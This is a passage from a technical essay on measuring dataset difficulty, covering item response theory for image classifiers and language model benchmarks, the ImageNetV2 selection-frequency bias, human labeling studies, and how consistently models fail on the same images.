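Item response theory uses more of the data than either kind of plot because it starts from a matrix of individual responses. For the original ImageNet test set, the trend line in the 2019 study uses only 67 accuracies, which summarize 3.35 million answers (67 models × 50,000 images). A fitted response model uses every answer and estimates a difficulty for each image.

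The difficulties and abilities are both unknown, so a common procedure, due to Birnbaum, estimates them in turn. It starts with rough ability estimates, such as the number of right answers, and finds the item parameters that best fit the data. Then it holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The individual answers also let researchers check whether the model is wrong. Lord describes a method, suggested by his colleague Ledyard Tucker, in which researchers group people by their score on a very long test and plot each item's success rate against that score. They then look for a way to stretch the score scale that turns every item's curve into a normal ogive. If none exists, the theory doesn't apply to the test. The assumption that the curves are normal ogives can fail because hundreds of items have to share one scale.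 For a single item whose success rate rises steadily from 0% to 100%, a suitable stretch always exists, so the assumption would merely define the scale.

The shift model of Recht and colleagues can't fail in this way, because it assumes only that difficulty is normally distributed in both test sets and makes no prediction about any particular image. A more demanding test would be to fit one response model to both test sets together, using results from the same classifiers on both, and check whether the second set's histogram of estimated difficulty looks like the first's shifted to the right.

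Fitting an item response model usually requires assuming local independence, which means that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. The trend line doesn't need this assumption. Recht and colleagues noted that their convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. A common scale of difficulty already predicts considerable overlap, but if similar networks share more errors than difficulty explains, their answers are partly redundant, and the estimated difficulties would look more certain than they are.

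### The guessing floor

Lord restricted his theory to questions that people can't answer correctly by guessing, such as adding up a column of figures. CIFAR-10 is more like a multiple-choice test with ten options. If even a hopeless classifier has a chance c of being right on each image, accuracy on a test set becomes

accuracy = c + (1 − c)Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Because the floor lies outside Φ, the probit of accuracy is no longer linear in skill. The trend on probit axes bends toward the point where both accuracies equal c.

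The next table shows this for a problem with ten classes and c = 0.1. Difficulty rises uniformly, by enough to lower every probit accuracy by 0.48 if there were no floor. The last column gives the new accuracy that a straight probit line with a drop of 0.48 predicts from the original accuracy.

| Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy with floor (%) | Probit drop | Prediction of straight line (%) |
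|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0 | 94.2 | 0.47 | 94.1 |
| 85.7 | 72.9 | 0.46 | 72.2 |
| 55.0 | 38.4 | 0.42 | 36.2 |
| 24.3 | 16.2 | 0.29 | 12.0 |
| 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.08 | 4.9 |

The guessing floor hardly matters above about 85% accuracy. At the bottom of the table, the straight line predicts an accuracy of 4.9%, well below the 10% that random guessing would give.

If c is known, subtracting it from each accuracy and dividing by 1 − c removes the bend. The result is the share of images that the classifier gets right without luck, and the probit transform of that share is linear in skill. This correction makes little difference for the 2019 CIFAR-10 models, since even the weakest scores 83.3%. It changes PyramidNet's drop from 0.45 to 0.46 and the smallest random-features model's from 0.50 to 0.53, and both changes are within sampling error.

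The correction is even smaller on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes, so it can't explain the unusually small probit drop of the weakest Fisher-vector model. To bring that drop up to the networks' average, the floor would have to be about 7%, roughly seventy times the accuracy of random guessing.

### Fitted difficulties for classifiers

A real classifier's floor may not equal one divided by the number of classes. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, examined this by fitting three-parameter logistic curves to 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, neural networks and nearest neighbors. One of their datasets, Cassini, has 200 artificial points in three classes, with noise added to a tenth of them. Another contains 270 medical records for diagnosing heart disease. They also included artificial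 classifiers, such as one that is always right and three that guess at random.

The fitted floors were unrelated to the number of classes. For four example points in the Cassini data, they were 0.18, 0.71, 0.05 and practically zero, although guessing among three classes would succeed about a third of the time. Averaged over all the points, however, the fitted curves gave the random classifiers a 35% or 36% chance of success, matching the 36% expected from the class sizes. A constant floor may therefore be reasonable for the average of a test set, but the floor of a single image is mostly an extra parameter that helps the curve fit.

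Discrimination was more informative. Twenty of the 200 points had negative discrimination, meaning that weak classifiers got them right more often than strong ones, and these were exactly the points with added noise. Many imperfect classifiers received a higher estimated ability than the one that was always right, because success on these points lowered the estimate. Once the researchers removed the points, the perfect classifier had the highest ability. The difficulty model cannot represent such images, since it assumes that a more skilled classifier is more likely to be right on every image.

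Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also sorted the heart data records into six groups by difficulty and plotted each classifier's accuracy in each group. These plots directly estimate the response curves in the difficulty model, and the curves crossed. A nearest-neighbor classifier was the best on easy and medium records but the second worst on the hardest. Each group had at most 45 records, so some of the crossing could be due to chance.

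Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) applied item response theory to ImageNet in *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter logistic curves to the answers of 91 networks on the original test set. Some were only partly trained, because a group of only strong models gives a weaker fit. The ranking by fitted ability was almost the same as the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical) of 0.98 or 0.99. Under the one-parameter model, the predicted number of right answers was typically off by 159 images, or 0.3% of the 50,000 in the test set.

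These figures don't show that the curves are right. When everyone has answered the same items, the best-fitting ability in the one-parameter model depends only on the number of correct answers. It is also the ability at which the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number. An exact fit would therefore reproduce both the ranking and the totals perfectly, even if the one-parameter curve described the individual answers poorly. The small discrepancies come from the approximate method of fitting.

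More usefully, ranking the 91 networks on just the ten images with the highest discrimination gave almost the same order as the full test set, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85. But Ramachandran and colleagues chose those images using the same networks, so the ten might work less well for ranking new networks.

### Fitted difficulties for language models

Recent work mostly uses language models as the test-takers, because benchmarks for them are expensive to run and many models have already answered the same questions. The largest test of prediction in this work is in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025). They fitted a Rasch model to a random four fifths of the answers from 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, then tested it on the remaining fifth.

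They measured predictive accuracy by the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the fitted model assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With one ability per language model, the AUC on the held-out answers averaged 0.83 across the datasets. Allowing a separate ability for each dataset raised it to 0.87. The two- and three-parameter models did no better than the Rasch model, probably because 172 test-takers are too few to estimate the extra parameters.

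One number per question and one per language model therefore predict a lot about individual answers. Even a perfectly correct Rasch model predicts only probabilities, so an AUC below 1 isn't in itself evidence against the model. Giving each language model a separate ability for each subject improved the predictions, which is slight evidence against the Rasch model because it means that some language models are better at some subjects than their overall ability suggests. Most of the predictive power came from the question difficulties, which a trend line between two averages doesn't test.

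Truong and colleagues also estimated a model's ability from 50 random questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.5 when they predicted from the model's average score. The comparison is not very informative, because an average score gives every question the same chance of success, which always produces an AUC of 0.5. But the experiment does show that difficulties estimated from other models carry over to the one being tested.

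This makes shorter benchmarks possible. In the procedure that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes for the two-parameter model, an evaluator fits the item parameters to the full response matrix of existing models, holds them fixed, and estimates only the new model's ability. The evaluator can then pick each question to suit the ability estimated so far, as some computerized exams do for people. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach the same reliability. They generated the responses of their 200 simulated test-takers from the Rasch model, so real savings could be smaller.

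With results from thousands of models, researchers can grade the difficulty of individual questions finely. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected published results for six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each benchmark, using between 4,354 and 5,870 language models and between 756 and 12,032 questions. To check the difficulty estimates, they sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal groups and tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. This confirms the order of difficulty for new models but doesn't test the shape of the curve, since any steadily falling curve would produce the same pattern.

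The fitted difficulties mostly had little to do with what people consider difficult. In two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, the correlations between fitted difficulty and the number of reasoning steps were 0.49 and −0.08. For school science questions, fitted difficulty was only weakly related to grade level or expert ratings. Fitted difficulty depends on the group of test-takers as well as on the question.

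*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses fitted difficulties to create a dataset shift on purpose. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 hard math questions, trained a program to judge which of two questions is harder, and used its judgments to train another model to rewrite questions in harder forms. On the rewritten versions of two competition benchmarks, the performance of 26 models fell by an average of 22%. The original benchmarks have only 40 and 30 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by two or three percentage points. The study shows that researchers can raise difficulty deliberately, but its small test sets are a poor basis for checking whether the shift is uniform.

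Translation is a more natural way to create new test forms. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three logistic models separately to each of 53 response matrices from two translated benchmarks, one of math problems and one of exam questions on many subjects. Each matrix covers one language, or one combination of language and subject. The same question can therefore be harder in one language than in another, whereas two image test sets can differ in difficulty only if they contain different images.

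### One scale for many benchmarks

The closest modern relative of the 2019 model works with averages as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for language models published by the research group Epoch AI. They assume that a model with capability C scores

σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. The 2019 formula for accuracy on a test set, Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), has the same structure. Capability corresponds to skill, D to the mean difficulty μ, and α to 1/√(σ² + 1), with the logistic function in place of Φ. Ho and colleagues likewise interpret α as reflecting how widely difficulty varies within the benchmark. Their model therefore predicts a straight line on logit axes between any two benchmarks.

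They fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Even though these figures are for the scores used in the fit rather than held-out ones, they are far below the 0.998 of the probit line between the two ImageNet test sets. Benchmarks of coding, mathematics and image understanding differ in much more than difficulty, and the errors reflect this. Several of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

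In a related test, Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's study of software tasks to relate capability to the length of task a model can complete, and held out the rest for validation. Capability predicted the logarithm of task length with an R² of 0.85.

The zero point and unit of the index are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The basic formula has no guessing floor, though Ho and colleagues point out that scores on four-option questions typically start at 25%.

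Epoch's index uses benchmark averages because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index. *Messier* (2026) describes a collection of results on individual tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A Rasch model fitted to these results ranked 74 models much as Epoch's index does, with a rank correlation of 0.84. For programming and mathematics alone, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.84.

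A single scale still can't represent a model that is strong at code and weak at images. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the Rasch and two-parameter models both impose one order on the test-takers, so a model with higher ability has a better predicted chance on every question. Its alternative also gives each model and question a position on a shared map, and the distance between them affects the chance of a right answer. Different questions can then be hard for two models with equal overall ability.

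## What makes the new images harder

Fitting a difficulty to each image shows which images classifiers tend to get wrong, but not why, because difficulty in the model is just a number with no link to anything in the photograph. The best evidence linking difficulty to image content comes from how readily people agree on what an image shows.

### Agreement among annotators

Recht and colleagues made three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only how they used the selection frequencies. The first is the matched version used for the main ImageNetV2 results. For the second, they drew ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. For the third, they took the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequencies.

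| Version | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) | Probit drop from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.34 |
| At least 70% | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.10 |
| Most-ticked | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | −0.07 |

The last column is for a model with 75% original accuracy whose accuracy changes by the average amount. That starting accuracy is near the middle of the range for most of the networks. The drop is negative on the most-ticked images, so that version is slightly easier than the original test set.

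The selection rule alone moves average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst networks tested, excluding AlexNet and the SqueezeNets. The new accuracies still follow a line in all three versions. Choosing images by human agreement therefore seems to control mean difficulty without much changing how the models rank.

The original images don't fit this pattern. Models score 11.8 points higher on them than on the matched version, even though their mean selection frequency was slightly lower, at 0.71, which should make them slightly harder. Across the three new versions, the probit drop shrinks by about 0.02 for each 0.01 increase in mean selection frequency. At that rate, a set drawn from the Flickr pool would need a mean of about 0.90 to be as easy as the original.

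### How matching on noisy measurements selects harder images

Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of this mismatch to the small number of workers. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it, but Recht and colleagues usually had to estimate it from only about ten answers. If the true frequency is 75%, an estimate from ten workers is typically off by about 14 percentage points.

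These errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but they don't cancel out, because the two sources of images differ. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates were mostly poor. If eight of ten workers tick a Flickr candidate, there is a fair chance that it is a mediocre image that scored well by luck. This is less likely for an original image with the same score. Matching images by score therefore tends to pair an original image with a worse one from Flickr.

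Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. If we flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins match the rigged ones on these flips, but they will average five heads in the next ten. The first ten flips can't reveal the mistake, because we used them to choose the coins. In the same way, the frequencies of 0.73 and 0.71 looked well matched because they came from the same answers that Recht and colleagues had used for the matching.

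A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution among the original images. (Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) With α = β = 2, the means are 50% and 60%. If k of n workers tick a Flickr candidate, its expected true frequency is (α + k)/(α + β + n). For eight ticks out of ten, this is 71%, compared with 73% for an original image with the same score. Matching the whole pool in this way produces a mixture:

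- a share n/(n + α + β) of the new images is distributed like the original images
- the remaining share, (α + β)/(n + α + β), is distributed like the unfiltered Flickr pool

With 10 workers, 29% of the new test set is in effect unfiltered. This share falls to 9% with 40 workers, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues mixed original and new images in the same grids and showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images' apparent two-point advantage became a 4.5-point deficit. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. This should hardly affect the difference between the two, because the workers couldn't tell which test set an image came from.

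The 2019 answers contain the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14. When they matched on five answers and checked the result with the others, the average selection frequency was two or three points lower than on the first five. They also used separate answers to remove the worst candidates before matching. The resulting set had almost the same measured selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but models scored about 3 points higher on it.

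They then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. This means giving more weight to new images that workers ticked often and less to the others. The estimates differ in how they deal with the noise that remains even with 40 workers:

| Method | Average accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by the measured frequencies | 5.7 |
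| The same, extrapolated to unlimited workers | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves for the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

For a model with 75% original accuracy, a gap of 3.6 points is a probit drop of 0.11, about a third of the unadjusted 0.34. The slope of the trend line on ordinary axes also falls, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The difficulty model predicts a fall of this kind, since a uniform probit drop of 0.11 gives a slope of about 1.07 near 75% accuracy, which is within the adjusted slope's margin of error. The adjusted slope is weaker evidence against overfitting than the original because it is no longer clearly above 1, though it isn't clearly below 1 either.

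The images in ImageNetV2 really are harder for the models, although the word "bias" may suggest that the accuracy drop was an illusion. Engstrom and colleagues found how the harder images got in. Their 3.6 points may also be too high. They did not model differences between strict and lenient workers, which would add more noise of the same kind. The original images had also satisfied two groups of annotators, years apart, while the new ones had satisfied only the second. But the lowest estimate depends on the choice of fitted curves, so the reduction to 5.7 points is the safer result.

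### People on ImageNetV2

Workers tick the new images less often, which suggests that people find them harder too. To test this, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), several of whom had helped make ImageNetV2, had five people label 1,000 original and 1,000 new images, shuffled together, choosing among all 1,000 classes. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports the results. The five had trained on other original images and written a guide to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image, so a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it had at least two right answers.

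The table gives their accuracies and those of three networks, along with the probit drops calculated from these accuracies. FixRes, the best of the three networks, had trained on a billion Instagram images.

| | Original (%) | New (%) | Probit drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 0.31 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 0.33 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 0.44 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.05 |
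| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.07 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.06 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.09 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.11 |

The five people lost half a point on average, while all the networks in the study lost between 5 and 8. The people also lost less on the probit scale, so their small loss is not explained by starting near 100%, where the percentage scale compresses differences. A probit drop of 0.35 would have taken them from an average of 95.2% to 90.6%, but they averaged 94.6%. FixRes, which was about as accurate as the people on the original images, lost 5.9 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* cites this result in arguing that an ideal classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap between the two test sets.

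However, these five people are a small and unusual group. All of them helped write the study, and three had reviewed labels for the same images more than six months earlier, although the other two did just as well. They also spent a median of 26 seconds on each image, whereas a crowd worker looking at a grid of 48 pictures relies more on first impressions. The new images may well be harder at first glance but no harder for someone who studies them. The labeling times offer slight support for this, since the median time was a minute or less for 756 of the original images but only 714 of the new ones. Networks were more accurate on these quickly labeled images, but ResNet-50 still lost 7.2 points on them between the original test set and the new one.

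### Images with several correct labels

Some of the difficulty may come from the scoring. If a photograph shows both a desk and a keyboard and the official label is "desk", a classifier that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong even though it correctly identified an object in the image. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) provides labels for all the valid objects in ImageNetV2 and reports that models are consistently more accurate on images with only one valid object.

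Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that images with more than one valid label explain much of the accuracy drop. They find that about 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 have multiple valid labels, compared with only 16% of the original images. Under ordinary scoring, their 315 models lose 6 to 14 points on the new images. When any valid label counts as correct, the losses range from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lose less than one point.

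These figures probably overstate the effect. The labels for the two test sets come from different annotation projects, and if the ImageNetV2 project accepted labels more readily, the gap would shrink for that reason alone. Shankar and colleagues used one procedure for both test sets, and their networks still lost 5 to 8 points when any valid label counted as correct. According to Anzaku and colleagues, that group also found a much smaller difference in how many images had several valid labels: 34.4% of new images and 30.0% of originals, in samples of 1,000 each. Extra objects probably account for part of the drop on ImageNetV2, but it is hard to say how much.

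### Tests on CIFAR-10.1

No crowd workers rated the CIFAR-10.1 images, so the evidence on what makes them harder comes from other experiments. Recht and colleagues found one small cause in the original test set. About 800 of its 10,000 images are near-copies of training images, with the same object in the same pose, and most classifiers get 99% to 100% of them right. CIFAR-10.1 has none. Without the near-copies, a model with 93% accuracy on the original test set would score about 92.4%, a probit drop of 0.04, which is less than a tenth of the average drop on CIFAR-10.1.

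They also looked at the new images that every model got wrong and judged them all recognizable. Since they had chosen these images themselves, they recruited nine graduate students for a fairer test. The students labeled 500 original images and 115 new ones in random order. These were about the hardest 5% of each test set, measured by how many models failed on each image. The students averaged 77.2% on the original images and 78.0% on the new ones. Four did better on the original images and five on the new.

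The images that are hardest for models are also hard for people, since the students got more than a fifth of them wrong even with only ten classes to choose from. But the new images were no harder for the students than the old ones. If difficulty had risen for people as it did for the models, the students' accuracy would have fallen by 0.48 on the probit scale, from 77% to about 60%. With 115 images, chance could hide a difference of a few percentage points but is unlikely to hide one of 17. The experiment doesn't cover the other 95% of images, on which people might differ in speed more than in accuracy.

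If the new images looked different in some consistent way, a network should be able to learn the difference. Recht and colleagues trained two networks on 1,600 images from each test set to tell old images from new ones, then tested them on 400 more from each. The best accuracy was 53.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have been no better than chance.

This is evidence against an obvious visual difference, such as duller colors, but not against a real shift in difficulty. Suppose a judge knows the exact difficulty of every image and nothing else. If the two difficulty distributions are normal and their means are 0.48 standard deviations apart, the smallest shift that fits the accuracies, the judge does best by calling an image new when its difficulty is above the midpoint between the means. The judge would be right only Φ(0.24), or 59%, of the time because the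 distributions mostly overlap, even though such a shift substantially lowers every model's accuracy. A network that also has to learn from 3,200 images how to recognize difficulty could easily do little better than chance.

In another experiment, Recht and colleagues added about half of the new images to the 50,000 training images, retrained a VGG-16 network, and tested it on the other half. In two attempts it scored 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. They concluded that either the shift is small or the network can't learn it. The second possibility fits the difficulty model well, because images that are hard for general reasons, such as an odd pose, should stay hard after the network has trained on a few others. But the new images made up only 2% of the enlarged training set, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Training on many more new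 images might still help moderately, and results from networks that never trained on CIFAR-10 suggest that training data does contribute to the difficulty.

### How long people need to look

Selection frequency depends on how strict the workers are, and model errors depend on which models are tested. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, wanted a measure of difficulty with fixed units, so they timed how long people need to see an image to recognize it.

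Mayo and colleagues took 2,500 images from ImageNet's original test set and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a collection of photos people took of household objects in their own homes. Both samples covered the same 50 classes. Each image appeared on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image followed immediately to stop the viewer from processing the afterimage. The viewer then chose one of the 50 class names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. After discarding faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers choose the correct class.

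Most images were easy. By one estimate, slightly under 90% of measured performance on these datasets comes from images that people recognize quickly. The hard images tended to have poor lighting, partly hidden objects or unusual examples of a class. Twelve people repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory and identified nearly every image correctly when given ten seconds to look. Most models, by contrast, were much less accurate on images that took people a long time to recognize.

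Viewing time therefore predicts which images within a dataset are hard for models, but it doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between datasets. Models do considerably worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even though the two have almost the same distribution of human difficulty. The accuracy gap between them also widens on images that take people longer to recognize. In most families of models, larger versions closed the gap on easy images but hardly closed it on difficult ones. CLIP, which also loses unusually little accuracy on ImageNetV2, was the clearest exception. All the images in the experiment were cropped around the object, so the viewing times don't reflect the difficulty of finding it in a cluttered scene.

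Mayo and colleagues also tried to predict viewing time from three measures of a trained network: how early in training it learns an image, how many layers it needs before settling on an answer, and how small a change to the pixels can alter that answer. All three were related to viewing time. Together they sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, which is better than chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. None of the 16 properties in an existing set of human annotations for ImageNet, which include pose and lighting, correlated with viewing time. Mayo and colleagues suggest that easy images resemble one another while hard ones are atypical in many different ways, in which case difficulty may have no short description.

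They did not time people on ImageNetV2. They estimate that a few hundred images and a few hundred dollars are enough to measure a dataset, so it would be cheap to test whether people take longer to recognize ImageNetV2 images than the originals.

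## Do all models find the same examples hard?

The difficulty model gives each image a single difficulty that applies to every classifier. Testing this assumption requires the individual answers in the response matrix, because two classifiers can both have an average accuracy of 75% and make all their mistakes on different images. If all models share one scale of difficulty, an accurate model should rarely miss an image that a weaker model gets right.

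### Agreement between pairs of models

Mania and Sra checked whether 66 of the ImageNet models in the 2019 study find the same images hard. For each pair, they measured the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. The share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of them. It would be 18.75% (0.75 × 0.25) for two models with 75% accuracy and independent errors, so these models agree far more than their accuracies imply. The share was also smaller when the two models were further apart in accuracy, as expected if models share a common scale of difficulty.

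In most pairs of CIFAR-10 models, the less accurate model correctly classifies fewer than 5% of the examples while the more accurate one gets them wrong. This is weak evidence that models find the same examples hard, because the models are so accurate. If two models were each 95% accurate and their errors were unrelated, the first would be right and the second wrong on only 4.75% of examples.

The ImageNet figures also give a rough estimate of σ, the spread of difficulty, which average accuracies alone do not determine. A classifier is right when difficulty plus noise falls below its skill. Two classifiers tested on the same image face the same difficulty but have independent noise, so their sums have a correlation of ρ = σ²/(1 + σ²).

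A classifier with 50% accuracy has a skill equal to the mean difficulty. For two such classifiers, the share we want is the chance that one sum is below the mean while the other is above it. For normal distributions, this is

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

There is no equally simple formula for other accuracies, but the share is easy to compute numerically:

| Spread of difficulty σ | Correlation ρ | Share, both models at 50% | Share, both models at 75% |
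|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 4.4 | 0.95 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

At 50% accuracy, a share of 5% implies a spread of about 4.4, and a share of 9% implies 2.3. Most of the ImageNet networks have accuracies closer to 75%, where the same shares imply spreads of 3.5 and 1.8. The estimates based on the 5% share are probably too high, because many of the pairs below 5% differ widely in accuracy and would have a small share even with a smaller spread.

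Another figure avoids this problem. According to Mania and Sra, earlier work found that two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For two models with 75% accuracy, this happens on 87.5% of images instead of 62.5%. Only one model is right on the remaining 12.5%, which is 6.25% for each model, and that share implies a spread of about 2.7.

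These estimates are only illustrations, since they assume that errors are independent once difficulty is known. If similar networks also share mistakes for other reasons, the formula overestimates the spread of difficulty. Still, the exact spread makes little practical difference if it is between 2 and 4. ImageNetV2 would then be 0.36 to 0.39 standard deviations harder than the original test set, which is close to the minimum of 0.35 implied by the accuracies alone.

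A wide spread in example difficulty also makes differences in the steepness of response curves matter less, which helps explain why such varied models stay near one line.

### Images that every model gets right or wrong

If difficulty varies this much, many images should be so easy or so hard that all models give the same result. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested this in *Trivial or impossible* (2021) with 13 networks, mostly versions of ResNet-18. They changed one aspect of training at a time, such as the random starting weights, the image order or the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The networks averaged 69% accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and wrong on 14.3%.

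They also measured error consistency, which is 0 when two models' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same images. It was around 0.7 regardless of which aspect of training they changed. Even two networks trained on separate halves of the training set agreed this well, so the agreement doesn't come from memorizing the same images. Wrong labels accounted for only a small share of the images that every network missed.

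Meding and colleagues conclude that difficulty is "dichotomous", with most images either trivial or impossible, and that reproducing their results requires a U-shaped distribution of the chance of success. This is compatible with the difficulty model, where the bell curve describes difficulty itself. In that model, the chance of success is Φ(s − τ), which is close to 0 or 1 for any image whose difficulty is far from the classifier's skill. When σ is well above 1, most images are that far away, so normally distributed difficulties produce a U-shaped distribution of the chance of success.

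A spread of 3 reproduces the measurements almost exactly. The table assumes 13 models with 69% accuracy and independent errors given difficulty:

| | All 13 right | All 13 wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 48.2% | 14.3% | about 0.7 |
| σ = 0 (all images equally hard) | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.32 |
| σ = 3 | 48.7% | 14.4% | 0.70 |
| σ = 5 | 57% | 20% | 0.82 |

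Setting the mean difficulty to give 69% accuracy leaves only σ to adjust. One value of σ fits all three measurements and is close to the 2.7 estimated from other models, so a single wide bell curve can account for both the trivial and the impossible images.

The fit is worse for images that are neither trivial nor impossible. Meding and colleagues found that the error consistency of many pairs of models approached zero on these images after the others were removed. With a spread of 3, error consistency should still be about 0.3, because some of the remaining images are harder than others. Either some pairs of models don't share an order of difficulty for these images, or the order is too weak to detect.

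Some of this disagreement may have little to do with differences between models. While one ResNet-18 was training, an average of 12.4% of the test images switched between right and wrong from one pass through the training data to the next. That is close to the 12.7% on which two separate networks with 69% accuracy and a spread of 3 would disagree. The 12.4% probably overstates the instability of a finished network, because the average includes the early stages of training, when a network changes quickly.

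Meding and colleagues repeated the count with 11 very different models, including CLIP, the heavily compressed SqueezeNet and a vision transformer (a network built on the architecture behind language models). Although they now allowed one model to differ from the rest, the trivial and impossible shares were slightly smaller, at 46.0% and 11.5%. Varied models therefore agree somewhat less than versions of one network. Because the rule allows one exception, any one model, such as CLIP, could disagree with the other ten on many images without changing either figure.

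People can often tell which images are hard for every network. Nine people looked at pairs of images, one that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, and identified which was which 81% of the time.

### The effect of architecture and training

Models can agree on the easiest and hardest images without ranking every image in the same order. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, examined how the difficulty of CIFAR-10 training images depends on the network. They used several measures of difficulty, such as a network's average error on an image during training and the number of times it learns and then forgets the image. They trained one network 40 times and several wider, narrower, deeper and shallower alternatives 20 times each.

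The rankings were noisy even for a single architecture. The typical image's rank differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%) between one average of five training runs and another. Changing the architecture made many images significantly easier or harder, by more than this noise could explain. With most measures, the scores of eight images were enough to tell perfectly whether a network was a ResNet or a VGG.

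This is weaker evidence against a common scale than it seems. The eight images were the most sensitive of the 50,000, and a statistically significant change can be small. Kwok and colleagues also compared the raw scores of different networks. If one network is simply more skilled than another, every image is easier for it, so many scores differ even though the order of difficulty stays the same.

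Comparing networks at the same overall accuracy removes this ambiguity. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) used what they call an accuracy profile to do this. They train a network many times and test it at successive stages of training. For each image, they plot the share of runs that get it right against the network's overall accuracy at that stage. The profile is a response curve for one image, with overall accuracy in place of skill.

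On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had similar profiles, but pretraining on ImageNet changed the profiles considerably. A ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 was much more like a DenseNet-121 trained only on CIFAR-10 than like a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The order of difficulty seems to depend more on a network's training data than on its architecture.

### Images that better models get wrong more often

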